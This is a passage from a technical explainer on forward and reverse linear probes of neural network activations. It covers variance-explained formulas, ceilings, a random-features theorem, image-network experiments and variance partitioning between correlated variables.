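| A | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 17 |
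| A | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 5 |
| B | (6, 4) | (7, 3) | 2 | 8 |
| B | (8, 2) | (7, 3) | 2 | 16 |
| C | (4, 1) | (4, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| C | (4, 3) | (4, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | | | 8 | 48 |

Here R² is 1 − 8/48 = 0.83. If the researcher had instead numbered the categories A, B and C as 1, 2 and 3 and used that number as z, the probe's predictions for them would have had to be evenly spaced along a straight line in that order, and R² would have been 0.21. Numbering them in the order A, C, B would have given 0.83 again, because the three means happen to be evenly spaced along a line in that order.

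Indicators avoid this problem but have a higher chance score. If the labels are random, K categories explain on average (K − 1)/(N − 1) of the variance across the N inputs used for fitting, or 9% for seven categories and 70 inputs. Scoring on held-out data removes this inflation, but every held-out category must also appear in the training data, because the probe has no mean to predict for a new one. Shen and colleagues used an indicator for each speaker, so they made sure that every speaker appeared in both the training and held-out data.

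The choice of encoding can decide the outcome of a comparison. Kutluozen and colleagues tested DINOv3 on 3D Shapes, a set of computer-generated images of simple objects whose colours, size and orientation are known. The trained network's reverse R² was 0.56 lower than the average for untrained copies when they coded cyclic variables as a sine and a cosine and left out the categorical ones, but 0.08 higher when they entered every variable as a rank number. Across three encodings, the sign of the difference changed for two of their six combinations of transformer and dataset. They conclude that a comparison of reverse scores is defined only for a fully specified set of variables and their encoding. Shen and colleagues found a similar effect in speech models, where the probabilities of all the possible speech sounds explained more variance than an indicator for a single sound.

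### Pooling or averaging over units

The pooled score is a weighted average of the separate units' scores, with each unit weighted by its variance:

R² = Σⱼ vⱼR²ⱼ / Σⱼ vⱼ,

where vⱼ is the variance of unit j. Imagine a layer of 100 independent units, one of which is proportional to z and has variance 100, while the others have variance 1 and are unrelated to z. The pooled R² is 100/199, or about 0.50. The average over units is 1/100, or 0.01. Both are correct, but the first is the share of the layer's variance that z explains and the second is the typical share for a unit.

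The plain average also depends on the axes used to measure the activations. If we rotate the layer above so that each new unit is an equal mixture, up to signs, of all 100 old ones, each new unit has variance 1.99, of which z accounts for 1. Every unit then scores 0.50, and so does the plain average. The pooled score stays at 0.50 because a rotation leaves squared distances unchanged. This is a strong reason to pool in a transformer's residual stream, where we can rotate the activations and the weights together without affecting the model's behaviour.

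Pooling has the opposite weakness, since multiplying one unit's activations by ten multiplies its weight in the score by a hundred. Rescaling every unit to variance 1 makes the pooled score equal to the plain average, so a large change in the pooled score after rescaling would suggest that a few high-variance units had dominated it. Kutluozen and colleagues tested DINOv3 on drawings of people and animals whose positions were the variables, and found that rescaling changed the reverse R² only from 0.181 to 0.175. On photographs of faces, it lowered the score of another image network, CLIP, from 0.192 to 0.152.

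### How the two probes' directions are related

For a single variable, one can calculate the reverse coefficients from the forward weights. Written with covariances, the least-squares formula for the forward weights is

β = Cov(h)⁻¹Cov(h, z),

where Cov(h) is the table of covariances between units. Multiplying both sides by Cov(h) gives Cov(h)β = Cov(h, z), and the reverse coefficients are Cov(h, z)/Var(z), so

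a = Cov(h)β/Var(z).

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues proved a more general version for any linear decoder of brain recordings, including decoders with several outputs, in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013). They call the forward weights a filter and the reverse coefficients an activation pattern. For a single variable, their pattern can differ in length from a, because they divide by the variance of the decoder's output, while the formula above divides by the variance of z. For ordinary least squares, the direction is the same.

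Their first example is the case described earlier, in which one unit mixes the variable with noise and another carries only the noise. Let

h₁ = z + n and h₂ = n,

where z and n are independent and each has variance 1. The forward probe recovers z exactly as h₁ − h₂, so its weights are (1, −1) and the forward R² is 1. The first unit has variance 2, the second has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. The formula then gives

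a = (2 × 1 + 1 × (−1), 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) = (1, 0).

The reverse probe predicts z for the first unit and 0 for the second. It explains a variance of 1 out of a total of 3, so the reverse R² is 1/3.

The irrelevant unit can have the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the first of two channels differs between two experimental conditions and the second has the same mean in both. The first channel's correlation with the condition is 0.83 and the second's is 0.04, but the best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. It uses the second channel to cancel noise in the first, which raises the correlation to 0.92. As before, multiplying the weights by the covariance table gives a pattern of zero for the second channel. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used classifier weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

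If the units are uncorrelated with one another, each reverse coefficient is the forward weight times the unit's variance, divided by Var(z), so the weights and coefficients are zero on the same units. If the units are correlated, the weights and coefficients can differ considerably, even without a pure noise unit. In the five-sequence example, the forward weights on the two units are 0.67 and 0.17, but the reverse coefficients are 0.8 and 0.7. This is because the second unit is nearly as strongly related to w as the first, but adds little to a forward probe that already has the first.

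The formula is exact if the forward probe was fitted by ordinary least squares. With ridge regression, Cov(h)β no longer equals Cov(h, z), and the result describes how the activations vary with the probe's prediction of z, which may differ from how they vary with z itself. When z is known, fitting the reverse probe directly is simpler and avoids this problem.

### Encoding models in neuroscience

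Neuroscientists have long fitted encoding models to recordings from sensory systems, and researchers later applied the idea to artificial networks. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) observed in *Probing artificial neural networks* that nearly all earlier probes of such networks had been decoders, and recommended encoders for comparing sets of features. If two sets are equally easy to decode, the one that explains more variance in the activations is probably closer to what the system represents. They add that the sets must be similarly complex. A list of every letter in a sentence would almost certainly predict a language model's activations better than grammatical labels would, without revealing much about the model.

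Brain recordings contain measurement noise, so neuroscientists often correct their scores for the reliability of the data. A trained network usually produces the same activations each time it processes the same input. In that case, any variance a reverse probe leaves unexplained comes from other properties of the input, or from a relation to the variable that the chosen functions don't fit.

Researchers also run both kinds of regression between networks and brains. *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) compared image networks with neurons in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. Some networks explained about 50% of the neurons' variance, yet contained many units that the neurons could not predict. Prediction between one monkey's neurons and another's worked equally well in both directions, so the asymmetry between networks and neurons suggests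 that the networks use features that the recorded neurons lack. York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the images showed ten kinds of object, and that the parts of the networks that matched the brain also predicted human behaviour better.

In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) trained an image network in a way that concentrated its variance in fewer dimensions. The share of its variance that macaque neurons could predict rose from 12% to 29%, while the network's predictions of the neurons got somewhat worse. Each percentage is a noise-corrected squared correlation averaged over the network's units, so it isn't comparable with a pooled R².

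The names of the two directions vary between fields:

| Source | Variable to activity | Activity to variable |
|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Reverse probe | Probe |
| Ivanova and colleagues | Encoder | Decoder |
| Shen and colleagues | Encoding probe | Decoding probe |
| Haufe and colleagues | Forward model | Backward model |

Haufe and colleagues' forward model is thus a reverse probe. Muzellec and Kar use "forward" to mean from the model to the brain and "reverse" to mean from the brain to the model. Their forward regression takes the network's activations as input, as a forward probe does, but neuroscientists would call it an encoding model because it predicts the activity of neurons.

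### Explaining a layer step by step

A reverse probe also produces residuals, the differences between the actual and predicted activations, and any pattern in them is a clue to what the probe left out. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) use such patterns in a method they call explanation via regression. They choose some functions of the input, regress the activations on them, and use R² to measure the share of variance explained. They then look for structure in the residuals and, if they find any, add a function that captures it and repeat the regression.

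Reverse probes suit representations whose shape isn't known in advance. Engels and colleagues found that two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, arrange the days of the week in order around a circle. Mistral 7B and a third model, Llama 3 8B, use such circles to add days, where the count starts again after seven. A circle occupies two dimensions, and neither coordinate alone identifies the day.

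A layer of two units might place the seven days at equal distances around a circle. A researcher who numbers the days from 0 to 6 and regresses the activations on that number would get an R² of 0.33. The day also determines the remaining 67% of the variance, because all examples of the same day have the same residual. Plotting the average residual for each day would show a regular curve. Replacing the day number d with cos(2πd/7) and sin(2πd/7) raises R² to 1.

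Seven indicators would also give an R² of 1, but they would do so for any arrangement of seven points. Since they predict the mean for each day, no function of the day can explain more variance on the data used for fitting. Their score is therefore a useful benchmark for a more specific hypothesis. If indicators explained 60% of a layer's variance and the sine and cosine explained 55%, the circle would account for most of what depends on the day. Another 5% would depend on the day in some other way, and the remaining 40% would depend on something else, such as the surrounding text.

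In ordinary text, the day and its context are related, since "Sunday" appears near different words from "Monday", so a reverse probe can attribute variance to the day that is due to the context. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) separates the two by taking 49,678 passages of web text that ended in a weekday and making seven versions of each, one for every day, with the preceding words unchanged. Each context occurs once with every day, so the day and context are independent, and variance due to one can't be attributed to the other because of a correlation between them. The paper used this dataset to test whether activations that fell between two weekdays had moved around the ring or been shifted by the context.

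In explanation via regression, adding functions can never lower R² on the data used for fitting, and a researcher who chooses functions after looking at the residuals may describe a pattern that exists only in that sample. The final set of functions therefore needs to be tested on inputs that weren't used to choose it. Residuals also show large patterns more clearly than small ones, so a variable that the network uses but encodes with little variance is easy to miss.

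## Why forward and reverse scores disagree

A forward probe can recover a variable perfectly from a layer while a reverse probe for the same variable explains almost none of the layer's variance. This can happen because forward R² is the fraction of the variable's variance that the probe explains, while reverse R² is the fraction of the layer's variance. Other variation in the layer lowers the reverse score, but it lowers the forward score only if the probe can't separate it from the variable.

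### The asymmetry formula

Let the activations be

h = Az + b + e,

where Az + b is the prediction of the best linear reverse probe and e is the residual. Least squares leaves e uncorrelated with z, because the probe could use any remaining correlation to reduce its error. The covariances of the two parts therefore add up:

Cov(h) = A Cov(z) Aᵀ + Cov(e).

The diagonal of Cov(h) contains the variances of the units. Its sum, the trace (tr), is the layer's total variance, so

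reverse R² = tr(A Cov(z) Aᵀ) / [tr(A Cov(z) Aᵀ) + tr Cov(e)].

Suppose a layer has 100 independent units, each with variance 1, and one of them equals z. The forward probe gives that unit weight 1 and the others weight 0, so the forward R² is 1. The reverse probe explains only 1 of the layer's total variance of 100, so the reverse R² is 0.01. Kutluozen and colleagues, who derive the formula, generalise this example. If each of k uncorrelated variables with variance 1 has its own unit, and M other units each have variance s², the reverse R² is k/(k + s²M). This approaches zero as M grows, while the forward R² stays at 1.

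The residual can also depend on z. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) gives an example about predicting one layer from another that also applies to probes. Let z have a standard normal distribution, and let a layer's two units have activations z and M(z² − 1), where M is a constant. A forward probe reads z from the first unit, with an R² of 1. But z² − 1 is uncorrelated with z and has variance 2, so the reverse R² is 1/(1 + 2M²), which is 0.33 for M = 1 and 0.05 for M = 3. A linear reverse probe therefore misses most of the layer's variance, even though z determines the whole layer. Adding z² as a second predictor raises the reverse R² to 1.

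### The order of the scores for a single variable

For a single variable, the reverse R² can't exceed the forward R² if both probes are linear, have no penalty and use the same data for fitting and scoring. The proof uses principal components. Let λᵢ be the variance of component i and ρᵢ its correlation with z. The components are uncorrelated with one another, so their contributions to the forward probe simply add up:

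forward R² = Σᵢ ρᵢ².

The reverse probe explains a share ρᵢ² of component i's variance, so

reverse R² = Σᵢ λᵢρᵢ² / Σᵢ λᵢ.

The reverse R² is a weighted average of the squared correlations, and the forward R² is their sum, so the reverse R² can't exceed the forward R². The scores are equal only if the layer varies along a single direction or if both scores are zero.

In the two-unit layer from the five-sequence example, the components have 90% and 10% of the variance, and their squared correlations with w are 0.625 and 0.025. The forward R² is the sum, 0.65. The reverse R² is 0.9 × 0.625 + 0.1 × 0.025 = 0.565, as before.

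The formulas also give a tighter limit on the reverse R². No component has a larger variance than the first, so the reverse R² is at most the forward R² multiplied by the first component's share of the total variance. If all d components have the same variance, the reverse R² is exactly the forward R² divided by d, as in the 100-unit layer.

The variances λᵢ don't appear in the forward score because the probe can compensate for a small variance with a large weight. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, give the weight on each component as

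covariance with z / (λᵢ + α/n),

where n is the number of inputs and α is the ridge penalty. Without a penalty, a probe can read z as well from a component with a variance of 0.0001 as from one with a variance of 100, although in their experiments, changing activations along such low-variance directions barely affected the output. With a penalty, the probe gives the small component much less weight. A strong enough penalty can push the forward R² below the reverse R², and so can sampling error on held-out data.

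### Several variables or several powers

With several variables, the reverse score can be higher than the forward score even without a penalty or sampling error. Suppose a layer has one unit, equal to the first of ten independent variables. A reverse probe that uses all ten explains the whole layer, so its R² is 1. Forward probes recover the first variable perfectly and the other nine not at all, so their average R² is 0.1.

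If the variables are uncorrelated, the reverse R² for the whole set is the sum of the reverse scores for each variable alone. None of these scores can exceed the corresponding forward score, so the reverse R² for k variables is still at most k times the average forward R².

Adding powers of one variable has the same effect. For the unit that stores w² in the Taylor probe example, a linear forward probe for w scores 0, but a reverse probe on w and w² scores 1. Kantamneni and colleagues used both powers, so their reverse scores could exceed those of a linear forward probe for w.

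### The ceiling

A reverse R² of 0.01 looks negligible, but no single variable could reach a higher one in the 100-unit layer. The predictions of a linear reverse probe with one variable all lie on a line, and with r variables they lie in a space of at most r dimensions. (Here r doesn't count constants or variables that are weighted sums of the others.) The variance of the predictions can't exceed the variance of the activations within that space, and no space of r dimensions contains more variance than the first r principal components. The reverse R² therefore can't exceed the ceiling,

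C_r = (λ₁ + … + λ_r) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d).

In the 100-unit layer, every component has variance 1, so the ceiling C₁ is 0.01 and z reaches it. Now suppose the variance of one of the other units rises to 25, which makes the total 124. This gives the layer a dominant direction that is unrelated to z. The reverse R² for z falls only slightly, from 0.010 to 0.008, but the ceiling rises to 25/124 = 0.20, so z now reaches only 4% of it.

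Dividing the reverse R² by the ceiling makes it easier to compare layers whose variance is spread over different numbers of components. Kutluozen and colleagues still report the raw score alongside the ratio, because a layer rarely attains its ceiling. It does so only if the predictions lie in the space of the top r components and the residual has no variance in the directions the predictions occupy. The ceiling also rises with the number of variables, so a ratio for 40 variables isn't comparable with a ratio for one.

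The same paper proposes a related measure, spectral concentration, which measures how close the leading components are to being linear functions of the variables, regardless of how much variance those components have. To calculate it, a researcher keeps the top r components, rescales each to variance 1 and computes the reverse R². This equals the share of each component's variance that is linear in z, averaged over the r components. It is 0 for the layer in which one unit has variance 25, because the top component is unrelated to z.

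The same calculation works with more than r components, but the score then tends to fall for any network, because r variables can explain at most r/m of the variance of m components when each component has variance 1. In one of the paper's tests, with 12 variables, the score for the image network DINOv3 fell from 0.26 with 12 components to 0.17 with 32 and 0.009 with all 768, where the limit is 0.016. A researcher can learn little about the network from that decline, so the score at m = r is the one to compare.

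### The random-features theorem

Kutluozen and colleagues developed these measures in October 2026 to question the common inference that a network must have organised its activations around a variable if a linear probe can read that variable accurately. They contrast two types of layer that would give equally accurate forward probes. In what they call a linear world model, the activations are a linear function of the variables plus a small remainder. If the remainder has σ² times as much variance as the linear part, the reverse R² is 1/(1 + σ²). In a kernel machine, the layer computes many nonlinear functions of the input, and some weighted sum of them happens to equal the variable.

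A theorem on random features shows that a kernel machine needs no training. Suppose that a variable can be written as an average over all possible random features,

z(x) = E[β(ω)ψ(x, ω)],

where x is the input, ψ(x, ω) is a feature with random weights ω, and β(ω) is the coefficient for that feature. A layer has only d such features, but a linear probe on them can compute the corresponding sample average,

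ẑ(x) = (1/d) Σᵢ β(ωᵢ)ψ(x, ωᵢ).

As with any average of independent random terms, its expected squared error falls in proportion to 1/d. If no feature is larger than K in absolute value and the mean of β² is at most B², the expected error summed over k variables is at most kK²B²/d. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, there is a linear probe with a total squared error of at most ε whenever

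d ≥ kK²B²/(εδ).

For example, if k, K and B are all 1, then 2,000 random features are enough for an error of 0.01 with 95% probability.

The theorem covers any variable that the random features can express with a finite B, which for rich features includes most smooth functions of the input. But B can be very large for a complicated variable, so we can't tell from the theorem whether 768 features are enough for a particular one. For an easy variable, even an untrained network can be enough. Lampinen and colleagues read the value of a single input digit from the last hidden layer of an untrained perceptron with at least 98% accuracy.

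### A simulation with two known variables

Kutluozen and colleagues tested their measures on perceptrons whose inputs depended on only two variables. They drew the variables uniformly from a square, passed them through 256 fixed random cosine functions and used the results as inputs. They left some networks untrained and trained others to reproduce the two variables through a linear output layer, with or without weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training.

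For untrained networks, the forward R² was already close to 1 at a width of about 100 units. The table shows the results at a width of 1,024.

| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Variance in the top two components (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | about 1 | about 0.2 | 25 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.784 | 80 |
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.994 | 99.6 |

Reverse probes can distinguish these networks where forward probes can't. The trained network had not become a linear function of its input, despite its high reverse score, because nearly every one of 2,000 test inputs activated a different combination of its units.

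The proposed explanation for the effect of weight decay is that an output layer needs large weights to read a variable from a low-variance direction, so penalising those weights favours storing the variables in high-variance directions. This is plausible, but the penalty applied to all the network's weights, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of penalising the output layer.

The middle row should be read against the ceiling. In a repeat run without weight decay, the reverse R² was 0.786 and the ceiling was 0.797, so the two variables explained nearly as much of the variance as they could. The leading directions corresponded to the two variables with or without weight decay. Weight decay mainly removed variance from the other directions.

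### Trained image networks compared with untrained copies

For a more realistic test, Kutluozen and colleagues generated cartoon scenes containing four people and two animals. They drew 10,000 layouts in each of two visual styles, undersea and American West. The variables were the 12 position coordinates of the people and animals. The table compares trained networks with untrained copies, averaged over the two styles. The last column shows the correlation between true and predicted positions when a forward probe fitted on one style was tested on the other.

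| Network | Forward R² (trained / untrained) | Reverse R² | Reverse R² / ceiling | Spectral concentration | Correlation across styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.257 / 0.023 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.188 / 0.023 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.169 / 0.024 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
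| DINOv2, base | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.224 / 0.028 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.26 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| DeiT, base | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.186 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.23 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP, base | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.174 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.325 / 0.220 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.40 / 0.35 | 0.27 / 0.46 |

All the networks except ResNet-50 are transformers. The DINO models were trained on images without labels, DeiT on labelled images and CLIP on images with captions.

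Training increased the base DINOv3 model's reverse R² about eightfold, but its forward R² only 1.4-fold. After training, the positions still accounted for less than a third of the variance that 12 variables could have explained. The trained network lies between the paper's two extremes, because the positions account for much more of its variance than in a random network, but much less than in a linear world model.

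The forward R² rose from 0.855 for the small DINOv3 model to 0.914 for the large one, while the reverse R² fell from 0.257 to 0.169. The ceilings implied by the table are about two-thirds for both models, so a more even spread of variance doesn't explain the fall. A probe can predict the positions more accurately from the large model, but a smaller share of that model's variance depends on them. This could be because the large model represents more of the images' other content.

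The untrained DINOv3 copies show the pattern we would expect from the random-features theorem. As their activation vectors widen from 384 to 768 to 1,024 dimensions, the forward R² rises from 0.45 to 0.66 to 0.74, while the reverse R² stays at about 0.02. The copies also differ in depth, so width may not be the only cause of the rise.

Raw pixels are a harder baseline to beat than an untrained transformer. On the same scenes, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, they had a forward R² of 0.995 and a reverse R² of 0.166, and reached 42% of the ceiling. The base DINOv3 model's reverse R² was only slightly higher, and its share of the ceiling was lower. An untrained transformer's random weights lose most of the pixels' linear relation to the positions, which explains some of the gap between trained and untrained networks.

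### Transfer between styles

If a forward probe relied on features specific to one style, it would fail on the other. Kutluozen and colleagues subtracted each style's mean activation vector before testing the transfer. They scored the transfer by correlation because the activations differed in scale between styles, which made R² meaningless. Without rescaling, R² was −58.8.

When the probes used the base DINOv3 model's patch vectors, averaged over each image, the correlation was 0.91 within a style and 0.65 across styles. For untrained copies, it was 0.51 and 0.23, so the gap between trained and untrained networks was almost the same across styles as within one. The trained network's directions for the animals' positions transferred especially well, with a correlation of about 0.76, compared with roughly zero for an untrained network.

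The paper treats this as its strongest evidence that training produces more than a rich set of features, but the evidence doesn't extend to every network. The untrained CLIP transferred almost as well as the trained one, and the untrained ResNet-50 transferred better than its trained version. The team left ResNet-50 out of its counts because the untrained copy had uncalibrated normalisation layers, but that reason doesn't apply to CLIP.

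### Photographs, and benchmarks where the comparison reverses

Kutluozen and colleagues also used 20,000 face photographs from the CelebA dataset, with 40 yes-or-no attributes as the variables, and three standard collections of images of simple objects. The table shows the results for the base DINOv3 model.

| Dataset | Forward R² (trained / untrained) | Reverse R² | Reverse R² / ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
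| CelebA | 0.39 / 0.07 | 0.17 / 0.07 | 0.28 / 0.07 |
| dSprites | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 |
| MPI3D | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 |

The CelebA faces gave results similar to those for the cartoon scenes. They also showed why the ceiling is useful, because CLIP had a higher reverse R² than DINOv3 (0.192 against 0.170) but both reached 28% of their ceilings. The forward comparison on the faces is less reliable because the probes used a fixed ridge penalty, which halved the untrained network's forward score on the cartoon scenes.

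On the three collections of simple objects, the untrained network had the higher reverse R². Each image shows one object against a plain background, so the object's position, size and colour account for much of the variation in the pixels. On 3D Shapes, the raw pixels had a reverse R² of 0.84. An untrained network whose activations stay close to its input can therefore also have a high reverse R².

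The untrained networks also had most of their variance in a few directions. The participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², is one measure of how many directions matter. It equals d if all d components have the same variance λᵢ, and 1 if a single component has all the variance. It was 1.9 for the untrained network and 4.4 for the trained one on dSprites, and 3.1 and 19.8 on MPI3D. This difference in spectrum explains the reversal on MPI3D, where dividing by the ceiling put the trained network ahead again. Dividing by the ceiling did not change the order on dSprites or 3D Shapes.

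The untrained network on dSprites is also a real example of a reverse score (0.61) that exceeds the forward score (0.16). The five variables were sampled to be nearly uncorrelated, and the reverse score is below the limit of 5 × 0.16 = 0.80.

According to the paper, low scores rule out a linear world model of the chosen variables, but a layer can score high without having one. The benchmarks support this, and they suggest that a reverse R² should be compared with the score for the raw input as well as the score for an untrained network.

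### Readable variables with little variance

Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, found that a probe could read a variable in a trained transformer almost perfectly, although the variable explained less than a tenth of the activations' variance. They studied how long a network keeps a variable in its activations as it reads a sequence. They generated each sequence from a tree, in which the top symbol produces a pair of symbols according to fixed rules, each of those produces another pair, and after five levels the bottom row has 32 tokens. The transformer saw only the tokens, but the 31 symbols above them were useful for predicting the next token. The transformer had five layers and predicted almost as well as the rules allow.

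At each layer and position, Cagnetta and Acevedo regressed the activations on indicators for all 63 symbols in the tree. They calculated the share of variance due to each symbol's coefficients. The table shows the share in layer 3 for the hidden symbol that governs the first eight tokens.

| Position in the sequence | Share of variance (%) |
|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5 |
| 9 | 71.4 |
| 12 | 14.1 |
| 13 | 8.5 |
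| 14 | 7.1 |
| 15 | 9.4 |

A linear probe could still recover the symbol for the first eight tokens with an R² of about 1 when that symbol accounted for 10% or less of the variance, because it had directions of its own. By position 13, the current token accounted for 20% of the variance, and a symbol governing the four tokens before it accounted for another 20%. A further 38% could not be written as a sum of functions of single symbols.

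High forward scores could be misleading in this study. Only 32 inputs are possible at the first position and 256 at the second, whereas the layer has 768 dimensions. With so few inputs, even random weights normally make every function of the input linearly readable. Correlations between symbols also raised the forward scores. A symbol had a forward R² of 0.11 to 0.23 wherever the layer encoded the two symbols produced from it. Cagnetta and Acevedo therefore relied mainly on shares of variance and used forward probes only as a check. Their results come from one set of rules and one training run.

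A variable's share can also depend on the order of training. In the network that Lampinen and colleagues trained to output one easy and one hard fact, the share of variance due to the easy fact kept growing long after the network had learned to output it. When they trained a network on the hard fact first, the gap between the two shares narrowed. Each fact determined one output, so the difference in their shares didn't reflect a difference in importance to the task.

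### Combining the two scores

Some researchers combine the two directions in a single number. *Reverse Predictivity* introduced the bidirectional predictivity index for comparing networks with brains, and Kostousov and colleagues give its formula as the harmonic mean of the two scores,

2FR/(F + R),

where F is the forward score and R the reverse score. The harmonic mean is low if either score is low, so a network can't make up for a poor score in one direction with a good one in the other.

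A single combined index doesn't show whether the forward or the reverse score changed. When Kostousov and colleagues concentrated an image network's variance in fewer dimensions, the index rose from about 20% to 31%, but only the reverse score had risen.

For probes of a single variable, the harmonic mean of the forward and reverse scores adds little information beyond the reverse score. The forward R² (F) is at least as large as the reverse R² (R) in this case, so the mean lies between R and 2R. If R is 0.01, for example, the mean rounds to 0.02 whether F is 1 or 0.5, even though the probe recovers only half as much of the variable's variance when F is 0.5.

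The index would also rank the DINOv3 models in the opposite order from their forward scores. On the cartoon scenes, the small model would score 0.40 and the large one 0.29, even though positions are easier to read from the large model. Reporting both the forward and reverse scores, together with the ceiling, is more informative.

### What low scores miss

The forward and reverse scores can both be low for a variable that a layer encodes clearly. This can happen when the relationship between the variable and the layer's activations is curved, as in the w² example when the reverse probe uses only w. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered grammatical structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. A failed linear probe therefore doesn't show that the structure is absent.

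Sparse variables, which are zero for most inputs, are also easy to miss. Suppose a property is present in 1% of inputs and raises one unit's activation by 3, and the unit also has independent normal noise with variance 1. The property adds 0.01 × 0.99 × 3² = 0.09 to the unit's variance. The forward R² is 0.09/1.09 = 0.08, and if the layer has 99 other units, each with variance 1, the reverse R² is 0.0009. Yet a random input with the property has a higher activation on that unit than a random input without it 98% of the time. This probability is the area under the ROC curve, which is a better forward score than R² for rare properties.

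A layer can also store more variables than it has dimensions, if the variables are sparse, by using overlapping directions, which is known as superposition. Kutluozen and colleagues point out that a linear probe can then fail even when the activations are a linear function of the variables, because other active variables interfere with the reading. For such cases they suggest using a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time.

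A variable in a low-variance direction always has a low reverse score. The forward probe can still recover the variable with little or no regularisation penalty, but a strong penalty may make the forward score low too.

| Forward R² | Reverse R² | What the scores support | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The variable is linearly readable and accounts for much of the layer's variance. | Whether an untrained network or the raw input would score as well, and whether a correlated variable is responsible. |
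| High | Low | The variable is linearly readable, but most of the variance has no linear relation to it. | Whether the reverse score is also low relative to the ceiling, and whether the rest of the variance comes from other variables or from a curved function of this one. |
| Low | High | The layer's main directions follow some combination of the variables or powers, from which a linear probe can't recover each variable. This can't happen with one variable and unpenalised linear probes fitted and scored on the same data. | Which of the variables or powers is responsible. |
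| Low | Low | The layer has no large linear trace of the variable. | Whether the encoding is curved, sparse, in superposition or in a low-variance direction that the penalty suppressed. |

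## Telling correlated variables apart

A variable can score well on a forward or reverse probe merely because it correlates with another variable that the layer represents. Suppose a layer has a single unit, h, which always equals a variable z₁. A second variable, z₂, has a correlation of 0.8 with z₁ and is connected to the layer only through z₁. A forward probe still predicts z₂ from h with an R² of 0.8² = 0.64, and a reverse probe predicts h from z₂ with the same R². A researcher who tested only z₂ would probably conclude that the layer represents it.

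### Unique and shared variance

A reverse probe can take both variables at once, so one can measure what each adds to the other. *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance* gives the usual formulas for two sets of variables, A and B:

unique(A) = R²(A, B) − R²(B),

shared = R²(A) + R²(B) − R²(A, B).

The unique contribution of A is the drop in R² when A is removed from the probe. *Stacked regressions and structured variance partitioning for interpretable brain maps* does the same with more than two sets, subtracting the score of the probe without A from the score of the full probe.

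The table applies the formulas to three possible layers, with the same correlation of 0.8 between z₁ and z₂.

| Layer | R², z₁ alone | R², z₂ alone | R², both | Unique to z₁ | Unique to z₂ | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = z₁ | 1 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.64 |
| h = z₁ + z₂ | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| h = z₁ − z₂ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.8 |

In the first row, removing z₂ costs nothing, which correctly shows that the layer depends only on z₁.

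The second row shows why a small unique contribution isn't evidence that a variable is absent. The layer depends equally on both variables. Its variance is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6 and its covariance with each variable is 1.8, so each variable alone explains 1.8²/3.6 = 0.9 of the variance. Removing either one lowers the explained fraction by only 0.1, because the two variables explain mostly the same variance. For a correlation of ρ, each unique contribution is (1 − ρ)/2, which approaches zero as ρ approaches 1.

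The shared part is negative in the third row because each variable predicts poorly alone but the two together predict perfectly. "Shared variance", which is a difference between scores, therefore isn't always an amount of variance.

When rival variables explain largely the same variance, the data may not favour any of them. Lescroart, Stansbury and Gallant (2015), in *Fourier power, subjective distance, and object categories all provide plausible models*, reported such a case in neuroscience. They scanned four people looking at 1,386 photographs and used three models to predict activity in brain areas that respond to scenes. One model used the coarse and fine patterns of light and dark in each photograph, another used the distance to the main objects, and the third used the kinds of object present. The models explained largely the same variance, so the team concluded there was no good basis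 for preferring one. A similar problem arises when several numerical methods have correlated intermediates, as in the harmonic oscillator study described later.

Lescroart and colleagues used ordinary least squares because a penalty on the weights complicates partitioning the variance. When the weights are penalised or R² is measured on held-out data, adding variables can lower R², so a variable's unique contribution can be negative.

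### Conditional probing

The equivalent remedy for forward probes is conditional probing, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, introduced. The researcher fits two probes for the same variable. One receives only a baseline B, which contains the rival information, and the other receives B together with the activations h. The score is

Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0]),

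where Perf is performance on held-out data, the brackets join two vectors into one, and 0 is a vector of zeros that takes the place of the activations. The more common comparison, Perf(h) − Perf(B), penalises a layer for lacking information that the baseline already has.

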